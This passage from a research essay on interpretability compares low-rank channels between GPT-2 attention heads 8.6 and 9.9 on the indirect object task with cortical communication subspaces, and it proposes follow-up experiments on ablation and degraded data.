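The weights connecting the two heads might have high rank even if the contribution passing through them has only a few dimensions. In that case, the low rank would come partly from the text. Researchers could repeat the analysis on different kinds of text. If the subspace changed, head 9.9 would be using different parts of a broader channel, as in the network that Barbosa and colleagues built. If it stayed the same, the two heads would have a stable low-rank channel despite their high-rank weights.

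Finally, the contribution might have many dimensions even on the indirect object task. The inhibition signal would then be only one of many signals between the two heads, and calling their whole connection low-rank would be misleading. The regression might still yield only a few dimensions, because weak signals barely improve its predictions. That result would suggest that cortical studies can also underestimate how many dimensions a connection uses.

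None of these results would show which directions affect the model's answer. To find out, researchers would have to remove each subspace from head 8.6's contribution and measure both head 9.9's attention and the logit difference. They could also compare the subspaces with the direction that most changes the mover heads' attention. Makelov and colleagues calculated this direction from a gradient, which works across prompts because the attention scores depend almost linearly on the residual stream.

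Finally, researchers could make the transformer data more like a brain recording by mixing each head's 64 numbers with a random rotation, keeping 30 from the sender and 15 from the receiver, and using only a few thousand tokens. If the regression worked on the full data but failed on this reduced data, the main problem for cortical studies would be incomplete recording, and larger recordings could help. If common input made it fail on both, recording more neurons from the same two areas wouldn't be enough.
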